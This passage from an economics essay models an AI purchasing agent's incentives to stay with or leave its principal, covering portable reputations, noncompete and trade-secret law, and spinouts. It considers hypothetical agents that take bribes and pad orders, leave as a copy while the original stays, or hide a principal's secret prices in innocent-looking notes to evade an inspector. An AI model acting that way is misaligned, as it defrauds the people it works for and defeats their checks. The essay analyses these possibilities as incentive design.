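A good reputation helps an agent only if it can prove that the reputation is its own. Cloudflare plans to give agents names that belong to a customer's account. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving each agent a decentralised identifier instead, a name that the agent or its owner controls through a secret key. Anyone can look up the matching public key and check that a message came from the holder. The name works across platforms, so an agent that leaves one doesn't have to rebuild its reputation.

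The agent's track record could then be stored as verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that make tampering detectable. The manufacturer might sign one confirming a year of completed orders. The agent would keep it and show it to the competitor, which would check the signature and decide whether to trust the manufacturer. But the manufacturer may not want to sign, since a good reference improves the agent's outside option.

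A reference that the issuer can revoke would serve both sides better than a record that stays on one platform. In the earlier case, the agent netted 6 a month, could get 4 elsewhere and took a bribe of 30 because it stood to lose only 18. Suppose that 1.33 of the 4 depends on a reference, which an independent issuer will revoke if the agent pads an order. An agent that cheats could then expect only 2.67 elsewhere, so it would lose 30, which just matches the bribe, while an honest agent could still leave for 4. Making the notes unreadable had the same effect on a cheating agent, but it also hurt an honest one.

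The arrangement depends on the issuer being independent of the manufacturer. If the manufacturer could revoke the reference, it could threaten to do so whenever it wanted to cut the agent's pay.

The effect of a bad record also depends on whether the agent has to keep its name. Tomašev and colleagues describe a type of identifier for temporary agents that anyone can create from a key without registering it. An agent with a bad record could create a new one and pass as a newcomer. The replacement-cost rule therefore applies to names as well, and a bad record can cost an agent no more than the difference between what trusted and unknown agents earn. Principals can widen that difference by offering newcomers less, but then honest newcomers earn less too.

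One remedy is to link each name to a person. Tomašev and colleagues discuss systems that confirm a unique human is behind an account, for instance by scanning an iris, as a way to stop anyone from claiming shared resources under many identities. Hadfield and Koh consider requiring every agent that makes a contract to be registered to a legally accountable person or company. Either approach would make it harder for an agent to escape a bad record. But if the accountable party is the manufacturer, the agent would also lose a good record when it leaves.

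It isn't obvious how long a breach should stay on an agent's record. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that broke a contract, perhaps by accident, should be permanently blacklisted. They cite several models in which erasing some records leaves people better off, as well as work by Harry Pei on players who can manipulate their own records. In Pei's work, cooperation always breaks down if those players are long-lived, but can sometimes survive if they have medium-length lives.

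Hadfield and Koh also raise the possibility of letting agents trade their records. An agent that could sell its reputation on retirement would have a reason to stay honest in its last month, when it has no future pay to lose. But the most likely buyer might be an agent whose own reputation was worthless.

### One copy leaves, another stays

Unlike an employee who resigns, an AI agent might be able to leave and also keep its job, if somebody copies its weights and memory to another machine. One copy can go to work for the competitor while the other stays with the manufacturer and keeps the stake.

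Suppose the purchasing agent nets 6 a month, could net 4 elsewhere, and forfeits a balance of 12 if it leaves. Normally, it would lose the 12 at once and 2 a month afterwards. If only a copy leaves, the original still nets 6 and keeps its balance, while the copy nets 4 elsewhere. An agent that counts both as itself gains 4 a month and loses nothing. Perrault and Wilder's experiment suggests that the description of a copy can affect whether a model counts it as itself.

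Copying weakens any hold that rests on information, because a departing copy can take notes, tuning and weights without depriving the original of them. Copies cannot share other resources as easily. A balance can be spent only once, and an hour of chip time or a key that never leaves its hardware can serve only one copy at a time. A principal that worries about copying should therefore rely on balances, chip time and hardware-bound keys.

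The manufacturer could also declare the balance forfeit if a second copy appeared. But the developer, the host or a thief might have made that copy, so the balance would be at risk no matter how the agent behaved.

Today an agent rarely gets to choose whether to leave. A hosted agent usually has no access to its own weights, so the people who run it are the most able to copy it.

### Knowledge that leaves in the work itself

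A competitor may be able to acquire some of the agent's skills without hiring it or gaining access to its files, weights or credentials. It would do this through distillation, which means training its own model on the agent's outputs.

Distillation limits the value of locking in the agent. If a competitor could train an adequate imitation of the purchasing agent for 60 units, it would pay at most 60 extra to attract the original. This worsens the agent's outside option and makes it less likely to leave. But the manufacturer can also train a cheaper replacement, using its records of every order the agent placed.

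If distillation lowers the agent's outside option by 1 a month and raises the manufacturer's by 1, the surplus in the joint condition is unchanged. If it raises the manufacturer's outside option by more than it lowers the agent's, cooperation becomes harder to sustain, even though the agent would gain less by leaving.

An imitation is likely to be weakest in situations that rarely appear in the outputs, such as a major supplier's bankruptcy. The manufacturer can also limit what outsiders see, but its orders must still tell suppliers which items it wants and how many.

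### Who holds each lock

An agent involves up to three parties. The developer trains the model, the host runs the computers, and the deployer puts the agent to work. In the purchasing case, the manufacturer is the deployer, and it controls less than one might expect of a principal.

| Resource | Who can usually withhold it | What the manufacturer can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time | The host | Stop paying for its own servers |
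| Model weights | The developer, unless they are open | Stop paying for access |
| Tuned model | The developer or host that stores it | Stop using it, and keep the training data |
| Memory | Whoever runs the store | Cut off access, if it runs the store |
| Supplier logins | The manufacturer and the suppliers | Refuse to renew them |
| Name and references | The platform or the issuer | Refuse to sign a reference |

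The weights would be the hardest resource for the agent to replace, but their developer has no particular reason to keep the agent with this manufacturer, since it earns as much if the agent's next principal rents the same model. The same is true of a compute host. The manufacturer itself can withhold mainly the agent's memory and logins. The agent can rebuild its memory in a few months, and a new principal will supply new logins.

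Divided control also makes the relationship less secure for both sides. The developer may retire the model, or the host may close the account, for reasons unrelated to the agent's behavior. If each of the three parties has a 3% chance of ending the arrangement in any month, the arrangement has about a 91% chance of surviving that month. This puts the monthly discount factor at roughly 0.91, before allowing for any impatience.

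When one company fills all three roles, as when a developer runs its own agents on its own servers, it can withhold the weights, computing time and memory together, so an agent that leaves has to replace them all at once. An honest agent is also more exposed, because the company could take everything from it with a single decision, and no separate host or developer would lose a customer as a result or have any reason to object.

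## Noncompete clauses and trade-secret law

Employers cannot erase what a departing employee has learned, so they have relied on the law to limit what that person may do next. Economists have studied these limits for decades, so there is better evidence about their harms than about any restriction on AI agents.

### What each restriction takes from the leaver

A noncompete clause is an employee's promise not to join or start a competing business for a set time after the job ends. Suppose the manufacturer employs a human purchasing manager in the same position as the agent. The manager nets 6 a month, could net 4 at a competitor, and would lose only 18 in future income by taking a bribe of 30. If a six-month noncompete limits the manager to work worth 1 a month, dismissal costs another 3 a month for six months, worth about 12.7 today. The manager would then lose about 30.7 by taking the bribe,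 and so refuses it.

The clause usually applies however the job ends, so an honest manager who resigns loses just as much as one who is fired. It reduces the value of leaving from that of a permanent income of 4 a month to about 2.6. The manufacturer could therefore cut the manager's pay by up to 1.4 a month without the manager leaving, though a cut that large would remove the deterrent, as it did with the agent.

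Trade-secret law is narrower. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The owner can sue someone who takes or uses it improperly, but that person can still work for a competitor. If 1 of the 4 units the manager could earn there came from knowing the manufacturer's secret prices, a court order against using them would lower the outside option to 3. The manager would then lose 27 by cheating, which isn't quite enough to outweigh the bribe. In a policy brief, Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) point out that every American state protects trade secrets, and many also allow noncompetes.

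The doctrine of inevitable disclosure can turn a trade-secret claim into something close to a noncompete. A former employer argues that the new job is so similar to the old one that the employee couldn't do it without using the secrets, and asks a court to bar the employee from taking it. The employer can make this argument even if the employee never signed a noncompete or took any files. In the best-known case, *PepsiCo v. Redmond*, a federal appeals court in 1995 upheld an order that for several months barred a PepsiCo manager from working at Quaker, which sold competing drinks. Courts disagree about the doctrine, and California courts reject it. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a judge can't restrict someone's new job merely because of what that person knows.

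Employers can also pay people to stay away from competitors. The law firm Nelson Mullins (2025) describes "garden leave" as a period in which employees keep their salary and benefits but don't work. In the manager's case, leave pay of 4 a month would exactly replace the competitor's offer. Full pay of 10 would be too generous, because the manager would receive it without the burden of working, which is equivalent to losing 4 a month. Six months of leave at full pay followed by the competitor's job would be worth about 61 today, compared with 54 for staying, so the manager would resign.

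Paid leave can spare honest employees who leave while deterring dishonest ones. Florida's noncompete statute lets an employer reduce salary or benefits during the restricted period if the employee has committed gross misconduct. A manager who took the bribe would then spend six months at 1, while an honest one would receive 4. The employer would save money by alleging misconduct, as it would by seizing a stake, but a human employee can at least dispute the allegation in court.

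### Mobility and pay

In 1985, an antitrust reform repealed Michigan's ban on enforcing noncompetes, apparently by accident. Because nobody had lobbied for the change, it makes a good natural experiment. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, Marx and colleagues compared inventors' job changes before and after the reform with those in other states, controlling for changes in the car industry. Enforcement made inventors less likely to change jobs, especially those with firm-specific skills or narrow specialties. Few other firms can use such skills, and a noncompete rules out the firms most likely to.

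Some people left their employers anyway and accepted a worse match. *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) finds that technical workers in Michigan became more likely to switch industry than similar workers elsewhere. Those who switched earned less, presumably because their skills were less useful in the new industry.

Noncompetes also appear to lower the pay of people who stay. When Oregon stopped enforcing them for hourly workers, those workers' wages rose by 2–3%, according to a Minneapolis Fed summary of research by Lipsitz and Starr. That average includes people who had never signed a noncompete, so the gain for those who had was probably larger. Wages rose more in occupations where noncompetes were common. Researchers who studied Hawaii's ban on noncompetes for technology workers also found that mobility and pay rose.

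An Austrian ban that covered only low earners had smaller effects. Young (2024), in *Noncompete Clauses, Job Mobility, and Job Quality*, estimates that the ban raised the share of workers changing jobs each year by 0.3 percentage points, or about 2%. Moves to better firms and moves with a raise increased disproportionately, but the workers' overall earnings grew no faster. A noncompete seems to reduce a worker's pay more when a competitor would have been likely to make an offer.

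In *Noncompete Agreements in the US Labor Force*, Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2021) analysed a survey of 11,505 people, of whom about 18% were bound by a noncompete and 38% had agreed to one at some point. Only 10% of employees negotiated over the clause, and about a third first saw it after accepting the job. Those who saw it earlier tended to be better off, though employers that disclose early may also treat their staff better in other ways. Noncompetes were common even in states whose courts won't enforce them.

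### An experiment with 14,000 job offers

*Clause and Effect* (Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr, 2026) directly tested what one employer achieves by adding or removing a noncompete, whereas comparisons between states show the effect of changing the law. In 2023, an investment firm working with the researchers offered about 14,000 freelance recruiters an hour's paid work reviewing eight résumés, with the possibility of more to come. Their contracts had either no noncompete, a six-month noncompete on page seven, or the same noncompete on page one with a separate signature. Every contract included a confidentiality clause.

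About four weeks after the recruiters finished, a competing firm offered them similar work. They could easily complete it by handing over the first firm's résumés. The researchers had slightly changed the wording of those résumés so that they could recognise any that were handed over.

Recruiters were 15% less likely to accept the first job when the noncompete was on page one, about the same effect as a pay cut of $12 an hour. The noncompete made no detectable difference when it was on page seven, where half of the recruiters who opened that version spent 2.6 seconds or less. The firm had set pay at random, and recruiters who signed a noncompete earned no more per hour than those who didn't.

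The clause had no detectable effect on who joined the competitor until the first firm sent everyone a routine reminder of their obligations. After the reminder, recruiters with a noncompete on page one of their offer were 36% less likely to work for the competitor than those with no noncompete, and recruiters with one on page seven were 52% less likely. These effects were similar whether or not the recruiter's home state enforced noncompetes, so recruiters' beliefs about the clause mattered more than its enforceability.

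Cowgill and colleagues think the page-one version had less effect because the recruiters willing to sign it were those who didn't expect anyone to enforce it. A principal that openly confines its agents might have the same problem if the agents that accept its terms are the ones that expect to evade them.

The noncompete did not protect the firm's secrets. Only 4% of the recruiters who finished the first job passed on any of its résumés, and removing the clause made no detectable difference, in a sample large enough to rule out even small effects. Higher pay from the competitor did increase sharing before the reminder. Recruiters' total earnings from the two firms were 12% higher without the page-seven clause and 17% higher without the page-one version.

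The experiment provides little evidence about long relationships. The first job lasted an hour, the firm had trained nobody, and résumés are a less tempting secret than source code. The recruiters also had little future income from the first firm to protect, so a noncompete might do more to discourage misconduct by someone with a career there.

### Who pays for the training

Employers defend noncompetes partly as a remedy for hold-up, since an employer that trains its staff may lose them to a competitor or have to pay them more to stay. Suppose a course costs a manufacturer 4 and makes its purchasing manager worth 10 more there and 8 more at a competitor. If they split the difference of 2 evenly, the manager gets 9 and the manufacturer gets 1, so the manufacturer won't pay for the course. If a noncompete makes the course useless elsewhere, they split the full 10, so the manufacturer gets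 5 and will pay for the course.

If the manager has to put in the 6 in fees and evenings instead, the clause has the opposite effect. It lowers the manager's reward from 9 to 5, so the manager doesn't take the course. Whether noncompetes increase investment in skills therefore depends on which side has to make it.

Cowgill and colleagues cite several studies in which workers with noncompetes earned more or received more investment from their employers. But employers choose whom to bind, and often add other restrictions too, so noncompetes may just be more common in better jobs. Jeffers (2024) avoided this problem by comparing states that changed how strictly they enforced noncompetes, and found that established firms invested more in physical capital when enforcement became stricter. This is evidence that firms value a stable workforce, but not that they train workers more, since equipment,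 unlike training, stays with the firm when an employee leaves.

Noncompetes can also make the next employer pay, because a competitor that wants the manager within the six months has to buy the manufacturer's consent. If the hire is worth 20 to the competitor, the manufacturer might charge 15 and share the expected proceeds with the manager through higher pay, which would give the manufacturer and the manager a reason to favour the clause. But a competitor that would gain only 10 from the hire won't pay 15, so the manager stays even when the move would have been worthwhile. Shi (2023) analyses clauses that extract such payments, and Cowgill and colleagues count Shi's model among those that support a ban on efficiency grounds.

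A manufacturer and an AI developer could make a similar deal at a competitor's expense, without consulting the agent. The developer might agree to keep a tuned model exclusive to the manufacturer unless a competitor paid for its release, and the manufacturer and developer could split the fee.

### The law in December 2026

The United States has no national ban on noncompetes. In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a rule against nearly all of them, which would have cancelled thirty million existing contracts, according to *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson and Holyoak, 2025). The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that district courts found the rule arbitrary and capricious and beyond the agency's legal authority. The FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025 and removed the rule from the federal regulations the following February (Federal Trade Commission, 2026).

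The FTC now challenges particular employers instead, beginning with the pet-cremation company Gateway, according to Morgan Lewis (2025). In Congress, a bill that Congressman Scott Peters announced in September would allow noncompetes only in certain cases (*Peters, Kean Reintroduce Legislation to Limit Noncompete Agreements, Boost Innovation and Productivity*, 2026). A second bill, reported in October, would ban them for employees earning under $100,000 a year (McGreevy, *GOP firebrand Luna joins California Democrat Khanna in surprising push*, 2026).

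State laws are moving in opposite directions. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 1155* (2026) voids all noncompetes for employees and independent contractors from 30 June 2027, including those signed earlier. It bars employers from telling a worker that a noncompete applies and requires them to make reasonable efforts to notify affected people that their clauses are void. These rules should reduce the number of people who obey unenforceable clauses. California, Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma already have bans, according to Faegre Drinker's *Washington State Bans All Noncompete Agreements Effective June 30, 2027* (2026).

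Washington's law also treats as a noncompete any term that makes a person repay or forfeit compensation for taking lawful work. If the purchasing manager were employed there, the manufacturer couldn't cancel the manager's deferred balance for joining a competitor, but it apparently could for padding an order. Employers can still protect some of their investment in training without keeping anyone out of a job, because the law lets them recover what they spent on an employee's education. They can do this only within 18 months of the start date, in proportion to the time remaining, and not from someone who leaves for good cause.

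Florida made noncompetes easier to enforce in 2025. The statute, in the Florida Senate's *Covered noncompete agreements* (2025), makes qualifying agreements "fully enforceable" and requires a court to grant an employer's request for a preliminary order against the employee or the employee's new employer. To have an order lifted, the employee or new employer needs clear and convincing evidence, for instance that the new work is not similar to the old. The law covers only high earners, and the pay threshold depends on local wages.

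Florida allows garden leave of up to four years, during which the employer must keep paying salary and benefits, according to the National Law Review. Each day of leave that the employee doesn't work shortens any later noncompete by a day. The cost should discourage employers from using long leave on people who know little of value, whereas adding an unpaid noncompete costs them almost nothing.

In the United Kingdom, judges decide noncompete cases without a statute. Ward Hadaway's *Restrictive covenants and reform* explains that a noncompete is generally unenforceable unless it protects a legitimate business interest and is reasonable in scope, length and area. DLA Piper's *Working paper seeks views on options to reform non-competes in employment contracts* notes that the previous government never acted on the three-month limit it announced in 2023. In November 2025, the Department for Business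 and Trade (2025) published a working paper on reform and invited comments until February 2026. The options range from a limit on length to a complete ban, according to Withers' *The Competition and Markets Authority publishes response on reform of non-compete clauses* (2026). The competition regulator has argued for reform on the grounds that job mobility is important to economic growth.

### Lawsuits between AI companies

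California courts don't enforce noncompetes, so an AI company there that loses staff to a competitor has to rely mainly on trade-secret law. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI under that law, accusing it of poaching employees and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026, finding that xAI had only pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time.

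xAI amended its complaint, and Lin dismissed it again on 15 June, this time without permission to amend. xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, to misuse trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) adds that, in Lin's view, asking a new hire to talk about past work doesn't amount to encouraging theft. The ruling leaves a lot of room for knowledge to move with people. xAI also sued an engineer separately.

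The court never had to decide how xAI could prove that OpenAI had used a stolen secret. In *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, Beck Reed Riden predicts that this will be one of the hardest questions in such cases. A stolen training method might leave no visible trace in the finished model, and the accused company holds the records that would reveal it. Sarah Tishler, a litigator at the firm, says suspicious timing, aggressive recruiting and even downloaded files are not enough on their own.

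The next test may come from Apple, which in July 2026 sued OpenAI, OpenAI's hardware subsidiary io Products and two former Apple employees. Apple alleges a coordinated scheme to use its confidential information to speed up OpenAI's move into consumer hardware, according to Law360's *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* that OpenAI asked for $1 million in legal fees from xAI days after Apple sued.

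### When the leaver is an AI agent

These lawsuits concern people who change employers. An AI agent can't sign a noncompete or owe anyone a duty of confidentiality, so the companies that develop and host it have to make those promises. The manufacturer could ask the developer to promise not to supply the tuned purchasing agent to competitors, and ask the host to promise to delete the agent's memory when the contract ends. The manufacturer could sue either company for breaking its promise.

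The new limits on noncompetes would do little for the agent. Washington's ban protects employees and independent contractors, and the agent is neither. A self-employed programmer who supplied the agent might be able to rely on the ban. Competition law might still restrict an exclusive deal between two companies, but its purpose would be to protect customers and competitors, not the agent.

Much of the appeal of noncompetes comes from the difficulty of separating a person's skill from an employer's secrets. Nobody can search the memory of a manufacturer's purchasing manager, so barring the manager from working for a competitor may look like the only safe option. But an inspector could search an AI agent's notes before it leaves, delete the manufacturer's prices, and let it keep its general lessons about negotiating. The agent would then lose only the value of the secret.

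The manufacturer shouldn't do the inspection itself, because it would gain by deleting too much. An independent inspector could still miss a price that the agent had hidden in an innocent-looking note, or a copy stored elsewhere. If tuning on the manufacturer's past orders has shaped the agent's weights, removing one supplier's prices is much harder than deleting a file. The argument for inevitable disclosure is strongest in this case, and the only sure protection may be to stop competitors from using the tuned model at all.

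The experiment with recruiters suggests trying confidentiality first, but an AI agent differs from those recruiters in important ways. It would read the clause on page seven and could look up whether a court would enforce it, so an unenforceable clause would probably deter it less. It could also pass on thousands of supplier records as easily as one.

The manufacturer can sue a human manager who takes secrets to a competitor, even when it can't prove that the competitor was involved, but if an agent does the same, it can sue only companies and people. Under the reasoning in xAI's case, a competitor that neither asked for the secrets nor knew of them might escape liability, unless courts attribute its agent's knowledge and conduct to it. The competitor's logs might show what the agent disclosed, if the competitor kept them and a court ordered their release.

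## Spinouts from Silicon Valley firms

When employees leave a firm to start a competitor in the same industry, economists call the new firm a spinout. Silicon Valley has produced many, and studies of spinouts give the best evidence on how the people who leave differ depending on how much they would lose by leaving.

William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the transistor, opened a laboratory in Mountain View, California, in 1956 and hired young scientists to make silicon transistors. Eight of them quit the following year. They found Shockley hard to work for, and he had turned to another device that they thought was too difficult to manufacture. With about $1.4 million from Fairchild Camera and Instrument, an East Coast company, they founded Fairchild Semiconductor nearby. Two of the eight, Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore, left in 1968 to found Intel. The law professor Ronald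 Gilson writes in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999) that scores of companies had a founder who once worked at Fairchild.

The eight took their skill with silicon, their contacts and their experience of working as a team. They also knew that makers of computers and military electronics wanted silicon transistors that few firms could supply, and IBM soon placed an order. They left behind the laboratory's equipment and patents, but their backer paid for new equipment. Unvested shares might later have held Noyce and Moore at Fairchild, but its parent company had bought out the founders in 1959.

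An engineer can also leave with an idea that isn't yet an invention. Gilson explains that an employer generally can't claim an invention that an employee conceives after resigning, and that the employer has to prove the idea came earlier. An engineer who never wrote the idea down leaves little evidence. Trade-secret suits also rarely succeed against people who took nothing tangible. *Born Different* (Baslandze and Vardishvili, 2025) quotes Roger Borovoy, general counsel of Intel, which was itself a spinout: "Don't let your employees do to you what you did to your former boss."

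### Culture, law and disagreement

In 1965, technology firms along Route 128, the highway around Boston, employed roughly three times as many people as those in Silicon Valley. Ten years later, Silicon Valley's firms employed about 15% more people than Route 128's, and between 1975 and 1990 they created three times as many new technology jobs.

AnnaLee Saxenian, who studied both regions, attributed the difference largely to culture. Silicon Valley's engineers changed jobs often, and turnover at its electronics firms averaged more than 35% a year in the 1970s. Former employees often sold to the firms they had left, or bought from them. Around Boston, engineers expected to rise within one company, and companies made more of their own parts.

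Gilson accepted this description but asked where the culture had come from. Massachusetts courts generally enforced reasonable noncompetes. Between 1994 and 1996, they granted eight of the ten requests for preliminary orders that they decided. California has refused to enforce noncompetes against employees since 1872, when it adopted a civil code that the lawyer David Dudley Field had drafted for New York, which never enacted it. The rule predates the electronics industry by decades, so Silicon Valley's culture can't have produced it.

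Like Washington's new law, California's rule protects some stakes that departing employees would otherwise forfeit. In 1965, the state's supreme court struck down a retirement plan term that cancelled payments to a former employee who joined a competitor.

According to Gilson, the ban solved a problem that firms couldn't have solved on their own. Suppose each of two firms gains 5 when the other's people bring their knowledge over, and loses 3 when its own people leave. If both let their people leave, each gains 2. But a firm that keeps its own staff while hiring the other's gains 5, so both keep their staff and neither gains. Silicon Valley employers sued departing staff at first, and accepted the departures only after the suits failed. Two manufacturers deciding whether to confine their purchasing agents could face the same problem, with no law to stop either from doing so.

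Data on job changes support part of Gilson's argument. In *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006) found that college-educated men in the computer industry changed jobs more often in Silicon Valley than in computer clusters outside California. Their 2005 working paper reports similar mobility in California's other computer clusters, which suggests a statewide cause, such as California law. But Californians in other industries, who were covered by the same law, changed jobs no more often than people elsewhere, so the law seems to matter mainly where people already have a strong reason to move.

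Steven Klepper, an economist who traced the origins of firms in several industries, argued that people leave a successful firm to pursue an idea themselves when they disagree strongly enough with its managers about which ideas are worth pursuing. Shockley's eight fit this account well. A firm that thinks an idea is worth 2 won't pay its inventor 10 to stay, even if the inventor can get 10 for it outside.

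Klepper's account explains why people want to leave and Gilson's explains why nobody stops them, so the two are compatible. Klepper's also fits the finding that leading firms produce many of the best spinouts, although Baslandze and Vardishvili point out that people at such firms may simply learn more or find it easier to raise money.

### Who still leaves when leaving is expensive

Suppose five employees would gain 1, 3, 6, 10 and 25 units by leaving. If they forfeit nothing, they all go. If their employer makes anyone who leaves forfeit 8 units, the first three stay, but the two who leave account for 35 of the 45 units that the five would have gained. The average gain among leavers rises from 9 to 17.5.

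A uniform exit cost therefore retains the people with the least to gain elsewhere. An employer that counts only departures would think the policy had worked.

Ganco, Ziedonis and Agarwal (2013), in *More Stars Stay, but the Brightest Ones Still Leave*, studied a less uniform cost, the risk of a patent suit. In their model, an inventor has an idea worth *v* to the employer and *a* outside. If the inventor takes the idea elsewhere, competition costs the employer a share λ of *v*. The employer sues with probability γ and pays legal costs of *L*. A successful suit costs the inventor an amount equal to *v*. The two sides bargain over pay, and the inventor leaves if

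*a* > [λ + γ(1−λ)] · *v* + γ*L*

Suppose an idea is worth 20 to the employer, which would lose half of that to competition if the inventor left. If the employer never sues, it will pay up to 10 to keep the inventor, so an inventor who could get 12 outside leaves. If it sues half the time, at a cost of 4, the inventor's expected gain from leaving falls from 12 to 2. The employer would pay up to 7 to avoid the loss and the lawsuit, so the inventor stays. But the threshold for leaving has risen only from 10 to 17, so an inventor with an idea worth 30 outside would still leave.

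The same threat has less effect on an inventor whose idea is worth only 4 to the employer. The threshold then rises from 2 to 5. Patent suits should therefore work best on people whose ideas the employer values highly and worst on those whose ideas outsiders value highly.

Ganco and colleagues tested these predictions on inventors at 129 American semiconductor firms, 80 of them in California. They used patent records to see who had moved within the industry, and measured each firm's reputation by the patent suits it had filed in the previous three years. Each additional suit cut yearly departures by almost 3%, or about 9% for a firm with the typical three suits.

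The suits also changed which inventors left. For each additional suit, inventors who moved produced 2.1% more patents a year at their new firms, and those patents drew 3.2% more citations. Before moving, they had produced 2.1% fewer patents a year for the old employer, with 4.5% fewer citations. So the "brightest" inventors in the title are those with the best prospects outside, who may not have looked like stars to their employer. This fits Klepper's account, in which people leave because their employer undervalues what they want to do.

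Firms might sue more when they have better technology, which would also give inventors a reason to stay. Ganco and colleagues therefore compared each firm with itself over time, and found the same pattern among people hired before their firm began suing. Suits by neighbouring firms had no detectable effect on departures. The evidence on citations before the move was weaker and lost statistical significance in one of the stricter tests. Output after a move partly reflects the new employer's resources, and patent records miss people who stopped inventing.

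Patents can also discourage inventors from leaving, even without a lawsuit. IESE Insight describes research finding that inventors became less likely to move once their employer held a patent on their work, because the patent made much of their know-how relationship-specific, useful only to the patent's owner.

Starr, Balasubramanian and Sakakibara (2018), in *Screening Spinouts?*, found a similar selection effect when people left to start firms. They examined 5.5 million new firms in 30 states and how strictly each state enforced noncompetes. Strict states might differ from lenient ones in many other ways, so the researchers used law firms as a comparison group, since no state enforces noncompetes against lawyers. They also compared spinouts with new firms whose founders came from other industries and so had less reason to fear a lawsuit.

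States that enforced non-compete agreements more strictly had fewer spinouts, but those spinouts started larger than other new firms and were more likely to survive their first years. *Enforcing Covenants Not to Compete* (2014), a draft of the same study, reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in strictness, a measure of how much states typically differ, lowered the yearly entry rate of spinouts by 0.13 percentage points. The same increase raised their starting employment by 1.1% compared with other new firms, and their chance of surviving the first year by 0.12 percentage points. Their founders had earned 1.7% more in their old jobs than other founders.

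These differences are small, but they fit the idea that a legal threat mostly deters founders with fewer resources, because the survival advantage shrank once the researchers accounted for starting size. A spinout that started large enough to withstand a lawsuit would have been more likely to survive anyway.

Founders in strict states also tended to come from smaller employers. In *How Noncompete Clauses Can Backfire* (Maryland Smith, 2017), Starr explains that large firms have more resources to pursue leavers and do so more routinely. How much a noncompete deters leaving therefore depends on who would enforce it as well as on what it says. Other new firms in strict states were smaller and less likely to survive their early years, perhaps because noncompetes made it harder for them to hire.

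Some of the departures these threats prevent would have increased the two sides' combined payoff. In the example with an idea worth 20, the inventor could get 12 outside and the employer would keep 10, for a total of 22. Staying together produces only 20, so the relational surplus is negative. The threat of a suit makes it positive only by lowering their expected total after separating to 15. The employer might have invested less in research if it had expected inventors to leave, but once the idea exists, keeping the inventor loses the two sides 2 units in total.

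A firm can keep its strongest employees more easily by offering better terms than by making it harder to leave, provided it values the work they want to do. Ganco and colleagues advise firms to tailor retention packages and share more of an idea's value with its inventor. A firm that makes leaving harder for everyone may pay more to hire people and still lose those with the best offers.

### What parent firms lose and regions gain

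Baslandze and Vardishvili measured how much a spinout harms the parent firm. They used patent records from 4,393 firms, each with a single departure, to compare firms whose inventor left for a new firm with those whose inventor moved to an existing one. In the year after a spinout, the parent's rate of innovation was about 8% lower than it would have been if the inventor had moved to an existing firm. The rate stayed about 5% lower for several years and recovered by the fifth, but the parent never made up the patents it had missed.

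Spinouts filed 54% more patents over their lifetimes than other new firms of the same age, state and field. After 15 years, 36% of spinouts were still active, compared with 20% of the others. The study counts any firm as a spinout if an inventor on its first patents had previously patented elsewhere, so it includes some firms that hired such an inventor but were not founded by one.

A parent company can also gain, for example by buying better parts from a former employee's firm. Gilson writes that Silicon Valley's many specialised suppliers let companies concentrate on one stage of production. But Fairchild, where many of the industry's founders had worked, lost its lead.

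Massachusetts enforced noncompetes even while Route 128 was ahead of Silicon Valley, which is a difficulty for Gilson's argument. *Covenants not to Compete, Labor Mobility, and Industry Dynamics* (Franco and Mitchell, 2008) presents a model of employee mobility that can account for both Route 128's early lead and Silicon Valley's later success. In the model, enforcing noncompetes helps an industry's first firms keep what their staff learn, but a region that doesn't enforce them gains later as trained staff found new firms.

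Suppose a closed region attracts 100 firms at the start and never gains any more. An open region attracts only 50, but spinouts increase that number by 10% each year. The open region overtakes the closed one in the eighth year.

The result depends on frictions that prevent an employer and a departing employee from making a better deal. Without them, an employer in the closed region could consent to a promising spinout in exchange for a share of the proceeds. Franco and Mitchell show that the legal explanation is coherent, but not that the law caused the reversal. The two regions also made different products, and comparing two places can't separate all the possible causes.

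Baslandze and Vardishvili modeled the whole economy to weigh parent firms' losses from spinouts against the wider gains. In their simulations, preventing all inventor spinouts would lower annual productivity growth by 0.33 percentage points. Ending noncompete enforcement would raise it by 0.10 points, even after accounting for the harm to parent firms. A principal deciding whether to confine its own agents has no reason to consider such gains to the wider economy.

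### Spinouts from AI laboratories

The AI industry has repeated much of this pattern. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI's direction. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company developing an alternative to the language models that Meta and its competitors favoured.

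These founders left behind their employers' model weights, code and chips. They took with them their knowledge of how to train large models, including which approaches had failed, and reputations that attracted colleagues and investors. Thinking Machines raised about $2 billion in its first funding round, enough to rent a lot of computing power. Fairchild's backer had similarly funded the eight employees who left Shockley, on a smaller scale.

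The founders were unusually senior, which is consistent with the selection effect, but a list of famous founders is poor evidence for it. A proper test would need data on people who considered leaving but stayed.

Equity can make these departures expensive. In 2024, reports revealed that OpenAI had threatened in its exit documents to take back shares that former employees had already earned unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and it dropped the terms. Its staff had reason to object, because when an employer can reclaim vested shares, employees risk losing pay they have already earned.

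People who leave an AI laboratory sometimes return. In January 2026, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, two of Thinking Machines' co-founders, went back to OpenAI. An employer that takes people back makes leaving less risky, but it may also regain what they have learned.

### How far the comparison with agents goes

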